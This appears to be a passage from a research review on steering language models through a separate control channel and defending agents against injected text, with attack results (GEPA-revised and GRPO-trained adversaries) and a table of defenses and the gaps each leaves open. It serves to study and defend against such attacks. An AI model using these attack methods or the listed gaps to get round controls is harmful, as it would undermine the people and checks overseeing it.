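1. The team splits educational web pages into segments of about 256 tokens.
2. Gemma 3 4B, an existing model, processes each segment. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features such as topics and styles, identifies the features present. For Mancelle-3B, the team reduced 65,536 features to 844 groups.
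3. An encoder, a separate part of the new model, receives a list of some groups that are present in the coming segment and some that are absent. The part that writes text can read the encoder's output but can't change it.
4. The model learns to predict the segment with the help of this list. At 15% of the boundaries, the team joins unrelated segments, so that the preceding text is a poor guide and the list is more useful.
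5. The model also learns to predict the next segment's features, so it can write when nobody supplies a list.

The team then fine-tuned the models on conversations. They steered Mancelle-3B towards a concept and let an adversary add text to the user's request, but not alter the control channel. The adversary tried to remove the concept while keeping the reply fluent. One attack used GEPA to revise the added text up to eight times. Another used GRPO to train a small Qwen model to write the text, so this attacker was itself a controller.

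The main comparison was with Pythia-2.8B, a model of similar size. The team fine-tuned two versions of it to follow steering instructions in the prompt.

| Model and steering method | Concept score kept against GEPA | Concepts removed by the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, settings derived from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, settings derived from a one-sentence description | 88% | 1 of 33 |
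| Pythia-2.8B, instruction in words | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia-2.8B, list of features | 73% | 11 of 33 |

Qwen2.5-3B, steered by an ordinary prompt, kept only 26% of its score against GEPA. When the adversary could add trained vectors instead of words, Mancelle-3B kept at least 81% and the two Pythia versions kept 33–42%.

The evidence for robustness is better than the evidence for stronger steering. Before any attack, Mancelle-3B followed its steering about as strongly as Qwen, more strongly than Pythia with methods added after training, and less strongly than the Pythia version that follows instructions in words. Mancelle-3B is a much weaker model than Qwen, solving 14% of the HumanEval programming problems compared with Qwen's 69%, though it trained on less than 5% as many tokens.

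Mancelle-400M provides a fairer test because the team trained an ordinary model of nearly the same size on the same data. After the attacks, Mancelle-400M scored 1.25–1.50 out of 2 for expressing the concept, and the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

A model can be open to steering through one channel and resistant to interference through another. But the steering channel carries only a mixture of topics and styles, so it couldn't carry advice to search the code for a particular function. It also has to be part of the model from pretraining, so it can't be added to existing closed models. If an attacker compromises the controller that sets the channel, the model's resistance to interference also makes it harder for the user's text to undo the damage.

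### Which defense covers which entry point

| Defense | Entry point it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the boundaries of requests | Feedback: fake scores in requests | False scores from the real scorer |
| Comparing several independent scorers | Feedback: false scores | Errors the scorers share |
| Vigilance harness | Controller: hostile advice | Bad advice that the model rates highly |
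| Giving advice a low rank | Place in the input | Bad advice that conflicts with no instruction |
| Adversarial training, as with GPT-Red | Place in the input | Unfamiliar attacks |
| Separate control channel | Place in the input | A compromised controller |

Zhao's team propose comparing scorers but didn't test it.

Proving who sent a message protects against impersonation, but it can increase harm when the genuine sender is compromised. Mao and colleagues tested this with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, in three agent programs. Guaranteeing that the subagents' labels were genuine raised the final harm score in all three, in one from 17.6 to 24.1. Hiding the labels improved most of the other measures, but final harm still rose slightly in two programs. Requiring a check before any change to the files changed final harm by at most one point in either direction and more than doubled the time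 per task in one program.

Limits on what the frozen model can do work whichever entry point an attacker uses. Software can block payments or deletions until a person approves them, even if the scores, the controller and the advice are all corrupt. The approval has to come before the action, because in Mao's experiments the harm remained in 96.1% of cases once a dangerous action was complete. These limits don't prevent harm from actions the model is allowed to take, such as giving the user a wrong answer.
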